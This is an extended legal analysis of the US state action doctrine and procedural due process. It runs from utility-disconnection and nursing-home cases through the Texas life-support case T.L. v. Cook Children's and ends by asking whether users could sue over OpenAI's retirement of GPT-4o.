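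Powell then applied the *Mathews* test. Losing heat or water even briefly can threaten health. Computer billing made errors likely enough to matter, and in New York about 16 percent of the complaints the state's utility regulator investigated had led to adjustments in the customer's favour. A meeting would be little burden, because the Memphis utility already allowed at least 30 days between sending a bill and cutting off service. The Court therefore required the utility, before cutting off service, to tell customers that they could dispute a bill and to let them complain to an employee with authority to correct it. The utility could still disconnect a customer if that employee found the bill correct.

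Justice Stevens dissented, joined by Chief Justice Burger and Justice Rehnquist. The utility cut off about 2,000 customers a month, handled more than 30,000 complaints of overcharging a year, and printed a telephone number on its notices. Stevens thought adults could find out how to complain about a bill, and that the threat of a lawsuit for damages protected them better than an informal meeting. Powell replied that the sums in dispute were usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The Crafts had also asked for an impartial decision-maker and a written decision, but Powell left those questions open.

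Catherine Jackson therefore lost at least the chance to talk to someone with the power to correct a mistake. The conversation might not have kept her electricity on, since she had months of unpaid service and a tampered meter. Because the city owned it, the Memphis utility had a constitutional duty that Metropolitan Edison did not. Regulation does not explain the difference, since Pennsylvania's commission regulated Metropolitan Edison extensively, while Tennessee exempted the Memphis utility from its commission altogether.

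The Memphis utility at first argued that its cut-offs were not state action, but later dropped the point. It was a division of the city, and the city council appointed its board. Government ownership can be less obvious. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, although Congress had declared that it was not a government agency. The government had created Amtrak by special law to serve public objectives and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Such a body must follow the Constitution in everything it does. Other private bodies are bound only for particular acts, and only if one of four routes applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Religious Charter Schools Remain Unlawful in Oklahoma After Supreme Court Judgment* (2025)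 describes an appeals court ruling that a body with some governmental powers acted as the state when it levied taxes but not when it fired an employee.

### Functions that only governments perform

A private body acts as the state when it exercises a power that governments have traditionally and exclusively held. The Court has applied this to private groups that controlled elections, to a company that owned an entire town, and to a city park that private trustees took over. Many public services, including schools and hospitals, do not meet the exclusivity requirement because they have long had private providers as well.

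*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) shows how narrow the category is. New York law required cable companies to provide at least one public channel, the city's contract required four, and the city chose a private non-profit organisation to run them. The organisation showed a film by two producers that criticised it, then suspended them, and they sued under the First Amendment. They lost five to four (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2019). Justice Kavanaugh wrote that providing a forum for other people's speech was not a function that only governments had performed. He listed other functions that had failed this test in earlier cases, including supplying electricity, running nursing homes, administering insurance payments and providing special education. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor argued that the city had opened the channels to the public and then handed its own responsibility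 to the organisation.

Developing and offering AI models would easily fail this test, because private companies have done most of it and no government has traditionally done it exclusively.

### Compulsion and significant encouragement

A private decision can also count as the state's if officials forced it or encouraged it strongly enough. The leading case concerned patients in New York nursing homes. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, paid for their care. The homes were either "skilled nursing facilities" or "health related facilities", which generally cost less. In December 1975 a committee of doctors at one skilled facility decided that two patients, Yaretsky and Cuevas, no longer needed that level of care. The city prepared to reduce or stop the payments, and the patients sued state officials over the lack of adequate notice.

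The parties settled the part of the dispute about committee decisions, which left the question of whether patients should also have notice and a hearing when the nursing home or the patient's own doctor decided on a transfer. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), Rehnquist wrote for the majority that the state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it has used coercive power or has given "such significant encouragement" that the choice must count as the state's own. Approving or going along with a private decision is not enough. New York required homes to complete assessment forms and try to move patients to the appropriate level of care, and it could fine those that broke its rules. But private doctors made the medical decision that a particular patient needed less care, using professional standards that the state had not written.

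Brennan, joined by Marshall, thought this misdescribed how the system worked. The state's scoring sheet gave a patient 105 points for being unable to walk, 20 for frequent urinary incontinence and up to 40 for confusion. A score of 180 qualified a patient for a skilled facility, and 60 for the cheaper kind. Brennan also cited a survey showing fewer than 10 percent of Medicaid patients in long-term care in Louisiana or Oregon were in skilled facilities, compared with nearly 80 percent in New York. He thought state budgets explained the difference, because patients' medical needs could hardly vary that much.

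Rehnquist replied that doctors could keep a patient in skilled care despite a low score, and that other questions on the form required medical judgement. The two sides agreed on much of the law. Rehnquist said that a real command from the state would raise "a different question", and Brennan accepted that a doctor's independent judgement is not the state's. They disagreed over how much judgement New York had left to the doctors.

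The same difference would matter if a legislature regulated old AI models. If a law required developers to assess their models but let them decide whether to withdraw them, retirement would probably remain a private act. A law that ordered developers to withdraw any model above a fixed risk score would look more like the system Brennan described, and users who objected would have a stronger argument that the state had made the decision.

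Courts have found compulsion most readily in race cases, such as when a local ordinance required a restaurant to segregate its customers. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court held that state judges could not enforce private agreements barring Black people from buying homes, because the enforcement was itself state action. Taken literally, that reasoning could apply to any private contract a court enforces, but judges have rarely extended it beyond racial discrimination. The Oklahoma Bar Association notes that coercion is often easy to recognise, while the line between proper and improper encouragement is hard to draw.

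### Acting together with officials

Private parties also become state actors when they use officials to take someone's property. In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil Co.* (1982), a fuel supplier sued a Virginia truck-stop operator over a debt. Before the court ruled on the debt, the supplier told it that the operator might dispose of his property to avoid paying. A court clerk issued an order based on that statement alone, and the sheriff served it, which tied up the operator's property. A judge cancelled the order 34 days later because the supplier had not proved the grounds for it.

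By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the supplier could be liable under Section 1983. The deprivation must come from a right or rule that the state created, and the defendant must be someone who can fairly be called a state actor. The supplier met both conditions because it had used a state procedure with the help of state officials. The operator could challenge the procedure itself as unconstitutional, but he could not sue under Section 1983 for the supplier's misuse of it, because a misuse of state law is not the state's own policy.

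### Entwinement

*Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001) concerned a nominally private association that regulated sport between schools. The association fined Brentwood Academy, a private school, $3,000 and barred its football and boys' basketball teams from the play-offs for two years over a letter its football coach had sent to boys who were about to enrol. Public schools made up 84 percent of the association's members, and officials from those schools ran it. Members of the State Board of Education sat on its governing bodies without a vote, and its staff could join the state pension scheme. Five justices held that the association was a state actor because of the "pervasive entwinement" of public officials in its structure.

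The school won on state action but later lost the case. It argued that the association had denied it due process by privately considering evidence that the school had no chance to answer. In 2007 the Court held that any such error was harmless.

Entwinement depends on public officials helping to run an organisation. For a developer to meet this test, public officials would have to hold a substantial share of its governing positions. A government that only buys the developer's products is not entwined with it.

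### Regulation, public money and permission

Catherine Jackson's case settled that regulation alone does not make a private company a state actor. The Court reached the same conclusion about public money in *Blum*, where the state paid for more than 90 percent of the patients, and on the same day in *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn*, the suit by dismissed school staff. Public funds had supplied at least 90 percent of the school's income in recent years. Chief Justice Burger compared the school to private companies that build roads, dams or ships for the government, whose acts do not become the government's even if they do no other work. Commentators and lower courts had spent the previous two decades asking whether a large enough subsidy would make a private institution a state actor, according to the encyclopedia entry *Blum v. Yaretsky 457 U.S. 991 (1982) Rendell-Baker v. Kohn*. AI developers such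 as OpenAI also sell services to public bodies, and *Rendell-Baker* suggests that those contracts alone do not make retiring a model state action.

A statute that merely permits private conduct does not make the state responsible either. In *Flagg Bros., Inc. v. Brooks* (1978), a city marshal evicted Shirley Brooks from her apartment, and a private warehouse stored her belongings. When she disputed the charges, the warehouse threatened to sell the belongings to cover them, which a New York statute allowed without a hearing. Unlike the seizure in *Lugar*, the proposed sale involved no official. The Court held that New York had permitted the sale but not compelled it.

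The reasoning is that a state could prohibit almost anything a company does, so if every failure to prohibit counted as support, all private conduct would become state action and the requirement would disappear. Stevens, dissenting, thought the statute did more than fail to prohibit the sale, because it gave the warehouse a power to settle a dispute in its own favour by selling someone else's property, which would normally require the owner's consent or a court order.

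In *Sullivan*, the case of the injured employees, the Court extended its reasoning about permission. Pennsylvania had generally required workers' compensation insurers to keep paying for disputed treatment until the dispute was over. It changed the law so that an insurer could file a form, which a state office checked for completeness, and stop paying while independent reviewers decided whether the treatment was reasonable. The injured workers argued that the state had encouraged insurers to withhold payment by creating this option. Rehnquist, by then Chief Justice, accepted that the change might subtly encourage them, but no more than any law that creates or alters a legal remedy does. Judges have disagreed about whether the same reasoning applies to a Texas hospital that uses a statutory procedure to withdraw life support.

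### Decisions since 2024

In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), the Supreme Court considered the opposite problem, a public official who claims to have acted privately. James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, posted about both his family and his work on his Facebook page. He deleted critical comments by a resident, Kevin Lindke, and later blocked him. Justice Barrett, writing for a unanimous Court, held that an official's posts count as state action only if the official had actual authority to speak for the state on the subject and purported to use that authority in the posts. A job title or an official-looking page is not enough. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply this test. Barrett based the test on the same principle as the company cases, that the conduct must be traceable to the state's power.

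The Court had a chance to say more about when private organisations count as the state in *Oklahoma Statewide Charter School Board v. Drummond* (2025). Charter schools are publicly funded, and private organisations usually run them under a contract with the state. Oklahoma's board had approved one that two Catholic dioceses planned to operate, but the state's Supreme Court held that the school would be a state actor and that the contract was unlawful. According to the case archive Oyez, one question before the U.S. Supreme Court was whether a private school's educational decisions are state action simply because it has a contract to provide free education. Justice Barrett did not take part, and the others split four to four, which left the Oklahoma ruling in place without explanation and set no national precedent.

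The Congressional Research Service reports that Oklahoma and the federal government, though on opposite sides, agreed at oral argument that the tests for private conduct were the wrong ones for the case. Both thought the Court should ask whether the government had created and controlled the school, as it had asked about Amtrak. If the Court eventually adopts that approach for organisations that provide public services under contract, whether an organisation counts as the state would depend more on who set it up and runs it than on what service it provides.

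Ordinary claims against private organisations still fail at the first step. In the Fifth Circuit's *Ramon v. Gladney* (2026), a plaintiff without a lawyer alleged that a private adoption agency had pressured her into giving up her child. The trial court had dismissed her Fourteenth Amendment claims because there was no state actor.

### Criticism and the defence of private liberty

In 1967 the constitutional scholar Charles Black called the state action doctrine "a conceptual disaster area", and later decisions have done little to clarify it. Similar facts can lead to different results, as with the warehouse in *Flagg Bros.* and the fuel supplier in *Lugar*. The deeper criticism is that private organisations can harm people as badly as governments can. Erwin Chemerinsky argued in *Rethinking State Action* (1985) that courts should abandon the doctrine. A court that dismisses a case for lack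 of state action protects the company's freedom but not the person it harmed, without comparing their interests. Chemerinsky would have judges make that comparison openly. Private defendants would still win many cases, but only after a court had considered their reasons.

The doctrine goes back to the Civil Rights Cases of 1883, in which the Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment did not reach private discrimination and struck down a federal ban on it in inns, theatres and public transport. According to the Oklahoma Bar Association's *End Running the First Amendment in Public Schools*, the later tests developed largely in response to the limits those cases revealed. Critics can point to this history as a reason to distrust the doctrine. Congress has since banned much of the same discrimination under its power to regulate commerce, which supports the defenders' view that legislation can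 reach private conduct that the Constitution does not.

Defenders of the state action doctrine rely mainly on the individual freedom that the Court says it preserves. If the Constitution applied to private conduct, a newspaper could not refuse a letter because of its opinions, and a family might owe a lodger a hearing. Before *Halleck*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was among those worried that a broad ruling could stop sites such as YouTube and Twitter from managing their own platforms, according to the Benton Institute's *First Amendment constraints don’t apply to private platforms, Supreme Court affirms*. Chemerinsky answers that judges could give those freedoms full weight when they made the comparison. But the newspaper and the family would still lose some liberty, because they would have to defend their choices in federal court under a balancing test whose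 result they could not easily predict.

The argument from liberty is weakest when customers have nowhere else to go, which was Marshall's point about the electric company. That point applies less well to AI services in general, because a person whose AI model disappears can usually switch to another company's. It is stronger for someone who depends on one particular model, because the developer may hold the only copies of the weights. But Marshall also relied on the state's approval of the monopoly and its close cooperation with the company, and a developer that is the only source of its own model does not owe that position to a state certificate.

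## Withdrawing life support: T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center

Metropolitan Edison could cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity without a hearing because it was a private company and Pennsylvania had only permitted the disconnection. In 2020 a Texas appeals court took a different view of a private hospital that planned to withdraw life support from an infant under a state statute, which offered hospitals immunity if they followed a set procedure. In *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, Justice Birdwell wrote for two of the three judges that the hospital was a state actor and that the infant's mother had a viable claim that its procedure was unfair. The third judge thought the hospital's decision was private. A legislature might offer AI developers similar immunity, so it matters whether accepting it makes a private organisation a state actor.

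### The procedure in 2019

The Texas Advance Directives Act governs decisions about treatment near the end of life. Section 166.046 deals with disagreements, including those in which a doctor wants to stop life-sustaining treatment and the patient or family wants it to continue. In 2019 it worked as follows:

- A committee at the hospital reviewed the doctor's refusal to continue. The doctor could not be a member.
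- The hospital told the patient or family about the review at least 48 hours before the committee met, and they could attend.
- If the committee agreed that the treatment was "medically inappropriate", the hospital gave them a written explanation and helped them look for another doctor or hospital.
- Treatment continued for ten days after they received the decision and the medical records. The hospital could then stop it, but still had to relieve pain.

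Doctors and hospitals that followed these steps were immune from civil suits, prosecution and professional discipline. A court could extend the ten days only if there was a reasonable expectation of finding someone willing to take over the treatment. The statute provided no appeal on the merits of the committee's decision. A doctor who helped draft the statute called it an "extrajudicial due process mechanism".

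The procedure was optional. A doctor could instead continue treatment until the family had a reasonable opportunity to arrange a transfer, but the statute did not give that doctor the same protection from civil suits.

### A Friday letter and a Wednesday meeting

T.L. was born eight weeks early in February 2019 with a severe heart defect. Her heart filled ninety percent of her chest, about twice the normal share. Cook Children's, a private hospital in Fort Worth, admitted her to intensive care the same day, and surgeons operated several times. The ventilator that helped her breathe scarred her lungs. When she became agitated, the blood vessels in her lungs could tighten and deprive her of oxygen, and even a nappy change could bring on an attack. After an especially severe attack in July, she needed the ventilator continuously, and her doctors kept her deeply sedated.

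The doctors concluded that surgery could do nothing more for T.L. and that she was suffering. Some nurses chose their shifts to avoid caring for her. Her mother, whose view was informed by her religious faith, did not accept that T.L. was suffering in the way the staff described or that she had no hope of recovery. Hospitals in Boston and Houston declined to take the child. In late September the attending physician asked the hospital's ethics committee to review the case.

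Doctors had urged the mother for weeks to let T.L. die naturally. The committee's chair and another member also spoke to her, but did not discuss withdrawing treatment. On Friday 25 October, she received formal notice of a committee meeting at noon the following Wednesday. The chair later testified that nobody had told her before then that the committee would make the final decision.

Twenty-two of the committee's 25 members attended, 19 of them hospital employees. None had been involved in T.L.'s care. The attending physician presented the medical team's opinion, and the mother and her father asked the committee to continue treatment. After all three had left, the members deliberated for 30 to 45 minutes and agreed unanimously with the doctors. A nurse supervisor delivered the written decision late on Thursday evening. It guaranteed treatment until Sunday 10 November, which left the mother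 six working days to arrange a transfer, but no hospital agreed to take T.L.

The mother sued under Section 1983 on the last day. She praised the hospital's care and challenged only its power to end treatment in this way. A judge temporarily stopped the hospital from withdrawing life support but, after a full hearing, refused an injunction that would have protected T.L. until trial. She appealed, and the appeals court ordered the hospital to continue treatment during the appeal.

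The state's Attorney General, whose office often defends Texas statutes, argued that this one was unconstitutional. In a brief that the Governor joined on appeal, he wrote that a hospital that refuses treatment denies the patient life "for the period of time that he or she would have lived". Supporters of the statute included the Texas Medical Association, the state's Catholic bishops and the Coalition of Texans with Disabilities.

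### Overriding a parent and defining a lawful death

The mother relied on T.L.'s right to life and on her own right to make medical decisions for her child. Both are long-established interests under the Due Process Clause, so the main dispute was over state action. Birdwell accepted that most medical decisions in private hospitals are private, but he held that this one was not, because Texas had delegated to the hospital two powers that only the state had ever held.

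One was the power to overrule a parent. Under the doctrine of *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), the state acts as guardian for people who cannot look after themselves. Texas courts had used this power to authorise treatment that parents refused, including a blood transfusion for the son of Jehovah's Witnesses. In *Miller v. HCA* (2003), parents had asked doctors not to resuscitate their very premature daughter, but a doctor resuscitated her and she survived with severe disabilities. The Texas Supreme Court ruled against the parents because the doctor had faced an emergency with no time to go to court. Birdwell inferred that, outside an emergency, only a parent or the state can make such a decision.

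Birdwell considered the reverse case, in which T.L.'s doctors recommended a heart and lung transplant and her mother refused. The committee could not have authorised the operation, and the hospital would have needed child welfare officials to seek a court order. He wrote that the hospital never explained why doctors needed the state's involvement to keep a child alive against a parent's wishes but not to let her die against those wishes.

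The other power was to decide which deaths are lawful. Texas defines homicide and created the right to sue for wrongful death. In a 1977 law, it first allowed terminally ill adults to refuse life-sustaining treatment by written directive, but that law did not provide for withdrawing treatment against a patient's wishes. On this reasoning, a statute that protects doctors from prosecution for such withdrawals does more than regulate medicine, because only the state can exempt an act from the law of homicide.

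Birdwell found some support in decisions from Washington, Arizona and New York, where courts had treated a private hospital's refusal to *stop* treatment as state action, partly because the hospital feared prosecution under homicide law. But New York's highest court later removed the state action discussion from the New York decision, and a threat of prosecution puts pressure on a hospital that an offer of immunity does not.

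### The safe harbour argument

The hospital argued that the statute was a safe harbour, which only protected doctors who made a choice already open to them. It said the relationship between doctor and patient is a private contract that either side may end, and that a doctor should not have to provide treatment she considers harmful. The federal appeals court that covers Texas had held in 1986 that a statute giving immunity to a hospital's peer review committee, which assesses doctors' work, did not make the committee part of the state.

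Birdwell disputed that the earlier right existed. In Texas, a doctor who withdraws must usually give enough notice for the patient to find a replacement, and a court said in 1927 that a doctor could never leave at a critical stage when nobody could take over. The hospital conceded that it had found no Texas case allowing withdrawal in circumstances like T.L.'s. The hospital's own role was even newer. Texas generally forbids corporations to practise medicine, yet Section 166.046 let a hospital committee decide whether treatment should continue. He distinguished this from peer review, which mostly judges care that doctors have already given, because the committee decided what would happen to a living patient.

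Justice Gabriel, dissenting in *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, thought the majority had confused the state's interest in a decision with responsibility for it. The state has an interest in many private decisions without being responsible for them. She relied on the exclusivity requirement in *Halleck*, the cable channel case, and on *Blum*, which held that the state was not responsible for nursing home transfers that depended on doctors' judgement. Texas set out steps for obtaining immunity but did not dictate the medical conclusion. Gabriel also feared that the majority had treated the gravity of the decision as a legal test. If importance were enough, Section 1983 would reach many private acts that the Supreme Court has held it does not cover.

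The dissent fits the U.S. Supreme Court's decisions better. The argument from homicide law would cover far too much, since criminal and tort law determine what private people may do to one another in almost every setting. In *Flagg Bros.*, the Court held that New York was not responsible for a warehouse's sale of a customer's belongings just because it had permitted the sale. Texas's immunity worked in much the same way, although the loss was far greater. *Sullivan* also supports the hospital, because Pennsylvania did not become responsible for insurers' decisions by giving them a new option to stop paying.

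Under *Blum*, it also matters whose standard the decision-maker applied. The Texas statute did not define "medically inappropriate", so the committee had to use its own judgement, which left the decision to a private body. A vague statute also makes any hearing less useful, so the omission hurt the hospital when the court considered whether the procedure was fair.

The majority's argument about parents is harder to answer, because governments do overrule parents and private citizens generally may not. Much depends on how one describes what the committee did. If the doctors simply declined to continue providing their own services, they were no more exercising a guardian's power than a surgeon who refuses to perform an operation a parent has requested. But the committee also wrote in its letter that allowing T.L. to die naturally was in her "best interest", which is what a guardian has to decide.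 In addition, she already depended on the treatment, and nobody else would provide it.

Even so, the Texas decisions that Birdwell used to show the state overruling parents concerned orders to give treatment, so they do not establish that governments have traditionally and exclusively decided when a private hospital may stop it. The Supreme Court has treated a private doctor under contract to care for prisoners as a state actor, but those patients were in state custody, and T.L. was in her mother's. A federal court would therefore probably side with Gabriel, although the Supreme Court has not considered a statute quite like this one. The majority also found state action under the Texas Constitution. Texas courts could read that constitution's due process clause more broadly than the federal one, but they have generally given the two the same meaning.

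The majority's reasoning would not readily extend to an AI developer. It depended on the claim that, without the statute, only a court could have overruled the mother. A developer does not need state power to stop running its own model, provided its contracts allow the withdrawal. A law that gave developers immunity from lawsuits for following certain steps would not let them do something that only governments had done before.

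### Notice, participation and help

The hospital had met at least the statutory minimum, so the majority's criticisms of what happened to the mother were mostly criticisms of the statute. Birdwell judged the notice by the standard in *Mullane*, the case about the bank's newspaper advertisement. The mother had two full working days and part of another to prepare. She needed a specialist to review the doctors' diagnosis and prognosis, but a 2017 survey found that new patients waited an average of 12 days for a cardiologist in Dallas or Houston and 45 days in Boston.

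The doctors had been discussing withdrawal with the mother for weeks, but in those conversations they did not tell her that a committee could decide the matter against her. The standard form that accompanied the notice did not make this obvious either. Its heading referred to a physician who "recommends against" treatment the family wishes to continue, which suggests that the choice remains the family's. Birdwell called the wording "anodyne to the point of subterfuge". The letter announcing the decision also called it a recommendation, although the chair testified that it was binding.

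The mother could give her opinion at the meeting, but the statute entitled her only to "attend" and did not let her question the attending physician or present evidence. Birdwell reasoned from *Goldberg* that a patient who will die without treatment needs a prior hearing at least as much as someone who depends on welfare. He read the case as suggesting that the family should be able to submit documents and expert testimony and cross-examine the doctors.

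The welfare hearing in *Goldberg* could be informal because a fuller review came later, but in Texas an informal meeting was the only review. Nobody transcribed it, and the chair had not read the secretary's notes, so a later court would have had little to examine even if the statute had allowed an appeal. Courts since *Mathews* have often required less than *Goldberg* did, so a right to cross-examine the doctors is not certain. The case for letting the family respond with another doctor's opinion is stronger, because the question was medical and the mother was not a doctor.

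The committee's chair testified that if the mother had brought a lawyer, a patient advocate or a medical expert, the committee would have "talked about" admitting them, but that its practice had been not to let medical experts attend. Birdwell noted that Texas courts require expert testimony to prove a terminal diagnosis in a malpractice suit. Without an opposing expert, the committee might have to rely on the treating doctor's word alone.

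Birdwell followed *Goldberg* in distinguishing the right to bring a lawyer from the right to have the state provide one. He also quoted a Supreme Court warning, from a case about ending parental rights, that few parents can understand expert testimony and fewer can rebut it. If the hospital had reported the mother for medical neglect, a court would have had to hear the case, and she could have had a free lawyer if she could not afford one. Birdwell also compared her position with that of the doctor recommending that treatment stop. If the hospital had questioned the doctor's competence, he would have had more procedural protection than she did, because federal law encourages hospitals to give doctors accused of poor work a hearing with at least thirty days' notice.

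### Who decided, and by what standard

The mother also objected that the hospital's own staff had judged the dispute. But in *Schweiker v. McClure*, the Medicare case, the Supreme Court did not treat a decision-maker's connection to an organisation as disqualifying unless the organisation itself stood to gain. T.L.'s mother would therefore have had to show that the hospital had a financial or other stake in ending treatment. The committee included a parent of a former patient, and the chair denied that it was a "rubber stamp". However, its members worked with the doctors whose judgement they were reviewing, and the hospital used the procedure only after relations with the family had broken down.

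Birdwell listed an impartial decision-maker among *Goldberg*'s requirements. In a footnote he added that if the statute protected doctors' consciences, as the hospital claimed, it gave the doctor and the committee a conflict of interest, because they could not easily defend their own moral position and also judge the child's interests impartially. Thaddeus Pope, a law professor whose 2016 article on the statute Birdwell cited, had already criticised its procedural safeguards. Pope considers a committee drawn from inside the hospital a poor substitute for an independent tribunal. A rule that members must not have treated the patient excludes people involved in the patient's care, but it does not address members' loyalty to their colleagues.

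Even a neutral committee would have needed a standard to apply. The statute allowed treatment to end if it was "medically inappropriate" but did not define the phrase. When asked what standard the committee applied, the chair said that it weighed "the burdens and the benefits" for patients. That involves questions of fact, such as whether surgery could help, and questions of value, such as whether more months of sedation were worth having. A ventilator that keeps a child alive has a medical effect, so the dispute was largely about values.

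Courts have developed standards for such cases. A competent adult's own wishes usually prevail. For an adult who can no longer decide, courts ask what the person would have chosen. For a child with no parent able to decide, they ask what is in the child's best interests, judged by objective evidence. Birdwell faulted Section 166.046 for using none of these standards and relying instead on a phrase that a committee could reinterpret in each case. A reviewer would also have had no way to tell whether the committee had made a mistake.

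The statute also did not assign a burden of proof, which determines the outcome when nobody is sure and matters more when a mistake would do more harm. If the committee members were evenly divided, or thought the medical evidence uncertain, the statute had no rule for whether treatment should continue. The only burden fell on the family, who had to persuade a court that a transfer was reasonably likely before the court could extend the ten days. By contrast, when a guardian and a hospital in Kentucky disagree about withdrawing life support, the side that wants to withdraw it must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence.

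On these findings, the *Mathews* test, which Birdwell also set out, favors more procedure. The private interests were the child's life and her mother's right to decide about her care. The risk of error was hard to measure, but a second medical opinion might have reduced it, and no later hearing could have corrected a mistake. More formal hearings would have burdened the hospital little, because its doctors invoked the process "maybe once a year".

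But if the doctors were right that T.L. was in pain, each additional week of procedure prolonged it. Someone who keeps receiving welfare during a dispute is no worse off for the wait, but a sedated child on a ventilator may be. The risk of prolonging pain is a reason to hold the hearing quickly and give the family ready access to an independent specialist, but it does not justify leaving the specialist out.

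### What the court decided, and what followed

The ruling concerned a temporary injunction, an order that preserves the existing situation until trial. The mother had to show a valid type of claim, a probable right to succeed and a risk of irreparable harm, but she did not have to prove that she would win. The evidence at trial could have been different, and the hospital could have tried again to show that its decision was private. The majority nevertheless wrote in places as though it had settled the law, stating that the hospital's decision "constitutes" state action. Gabriel objected that this language went beyond the question before the court. She thought readers should take the opinion to mean only that the mother had raised a genuine issue for trial, and she disagreed even with that.

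The Texas Supreme Court denied the hospital's petition for review in October 2020. The hospital then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case, contesting the finding of state action, and the Court denied its petition on 11 January 2021. Neither denial endorsed the majority's reasoning. The U.S. Supreme Court denies most petitions without expressing a view, and the Texas Supreme Court marks a petition "refused" rather than "denied" when it wants to adopt the lower court's reasoning.

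T.L. went home in April 2022, almost two and a half years after the date the hospital could have stopped treatment. At the 2019 hearing, the attending physician had testified that she would probably not live another six months, even on life support. He was wrong, which is some evidence of the value of a second opinion. But it does not show that the committee was wrong to rely on a finding that her condition was irreversible. That finding did not depend on how long she might live, and a child can leave hospital while still seriously ill.

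Her discharge also removed the reason for the injunction. No reported judgment after a trial decided whether the Texas procedure violated due process, so the 2020 opinion remains a preliminary ruling by a state intermediate appeals court.

Earlier challenges had ended sooner. In *Kelly v. Houston Methodist*, Evelyn Kelly challenged the same statute after the hospital's committee decided to stop treating her adult son, Chris Dunn. He died in December 2015 while still receiving treatment, and in 2019 a Houston appeals court dismissed the case as moot because there was no longer a live dispute. In a 2007 case from Austin, a sixteen-month-old boy died before the court's injunction hearing. In a 2005 Houston case, a mother asked only for more time to find another hospital. The judge refused, and her baby died after the hospital removed him from the ventilator.

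T.L.'s case went further because court orders kept her alive while lawyers argued about the procedure. Without such an order, withdrawing life support can end the family's lawsuit. Retiring an AI model need not end a lawsuit if the developer keeps the weights, because the developer could put the model back into service after a court ruled. Deleting the only copy of the weights would be closer to the Texas cases.

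### The 2023 amendments

In 2023 the Texas Legislature rewrote much of the procedure through HB 3162. The procedure now applies only to patients who are incompetent or cannot communicate. Families must receive written notice at least seven calendar days before the meeting, including the factors the committee will consider. They have the right to "attend and participate", to explain why they want treatment to continue, and to respond to what the committee hears in the open part of the meeting. Besides close relatives, they may bring up to four people, who can include a lawyer and a doctor.

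The committee must consider whether treatment would prolong dying, cause severe pain that outweighs its benefit, seriously worsen other life-threatening problems, meet the prevailing standard of care, or go against the patient's documented wishes. It may not judge the patient's quality of life. These factors would have given T.L.'s mother something specific to answer, although the law does not assign them weights. The committee must also explain its reasoning in writing and list the hospitals that staff contacted before the meeting about a transfer, with any reasons those hospitals gave for refusing.

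The period for finding a transfer is now 25 days. The first hospital must perform a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck) or insert a feeding tube if another hospital says this would make it more likely to accept the patient, the family consents, and certain medical conditions are met. The 25 days then start after the procedure. Hospitals must also report each use of the process to a state commission, which publishes combined figures every year.

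The Texas Legislature may have made the state action argument a little stronger by defining more of the standard. Some of the factors in a Texas committee's decision now come from the state, whereas the standards in *Blum* came from the medical profession. But the committee only has to consider those factors, and doctors still make the medical judgement, so *Blum* continues to favour the hospital.

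The table compares the main complaints in T.L.'s case with the law before and after the change. The majority made most of these complaints, but those about the short transfer period and the committee's membership came from the mother.

| Complaint | Law in 2019 | After HB 3162 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little notice | 48 hours | Seven calendar days, in writing |
| No real participation | Right to attend | Right to attend, explain and respond |
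| No assured help from a lawyer or doctor | Not mentioned | Family may bring both |
| Undefined standard | "Medically inappropriate" | Same phrase, with listed factors |
| No burden of proof | None stated | None stated |
| Too little time to transfer | 10 days | 25 days |
| Hospital's own committee decides | Yes | Yes |
| No appeal on the merits | Extension of time only | Extension of time only |

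The amendments also do not require the evidentiary hearing that Birdwell drew from *Goldberg*. They give families no express right to cross-examine the doctors, and a hospital may adopt a policy stating that the meeting is not a legal proceeding. The committee still deliberates in private, but the law now excludes the treating doctors as well as the family from the deliberations.

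## The retirement of GPT-4o: what users could claim

T.L.'s mother persuaded a Texas court that a private hospital had exercised the state's power over her child. People who lost access to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, would have a much weaker argument that the government was responsible. They would also have to show that they had a right to the model, and OpenAI's terms of service provide little support for that claim.

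### How OpenAI withdrew the model

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and first tried to retire it in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. So many users protested that the company soon restored the model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to keep it available to paying adults. But on 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said API access would not change "at this time".

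OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had asked for, and because only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's user base, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI officials had also found the model's harmful effects hard to contain and preferred to move people to safer alternatives. Doctors had linked GPT-4o to delusions. In early February a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

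Many users wanted to keep the model, and some thought they owed it their lives. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. More than 20,000 people signed petitions. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking public promises about the model's future and of failing to give "plenty of notice". Users had 15 days' notice, a quarter of the minimum that Anthropic promises for its own models. The consolidated lawsuits concerned harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done, not the loss of a model, so they did not help these users.

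### Whether OpenAI acted as the state

A user who sued OpenAI for denying due process would first have to show state action by one of the routes that the electricity and nursing home cases left open.

| Route | What a user would have to show | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Government control | A government created OpenAI and permanently appoints most of its directors | Private founders created it, and no government appoints its directors |
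| Public function | Governments have traditionally and exclusively offered this service | Private companies built the chatbot industry |
| Compulsion | Officials ordered the retirement or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was theirs | OpenAI chose the model, the date and the replacement |
| Joint action | Officials helped OpenAI take something from users | OpenAI changed its own software without a clerk, a sheriff or a court order |
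| Entwinement | Public officials hold a substantial share of OpenAI's governing positions | A retired general, Paul Nakasone, joined the board in 2024, but he no longer acts for the government |

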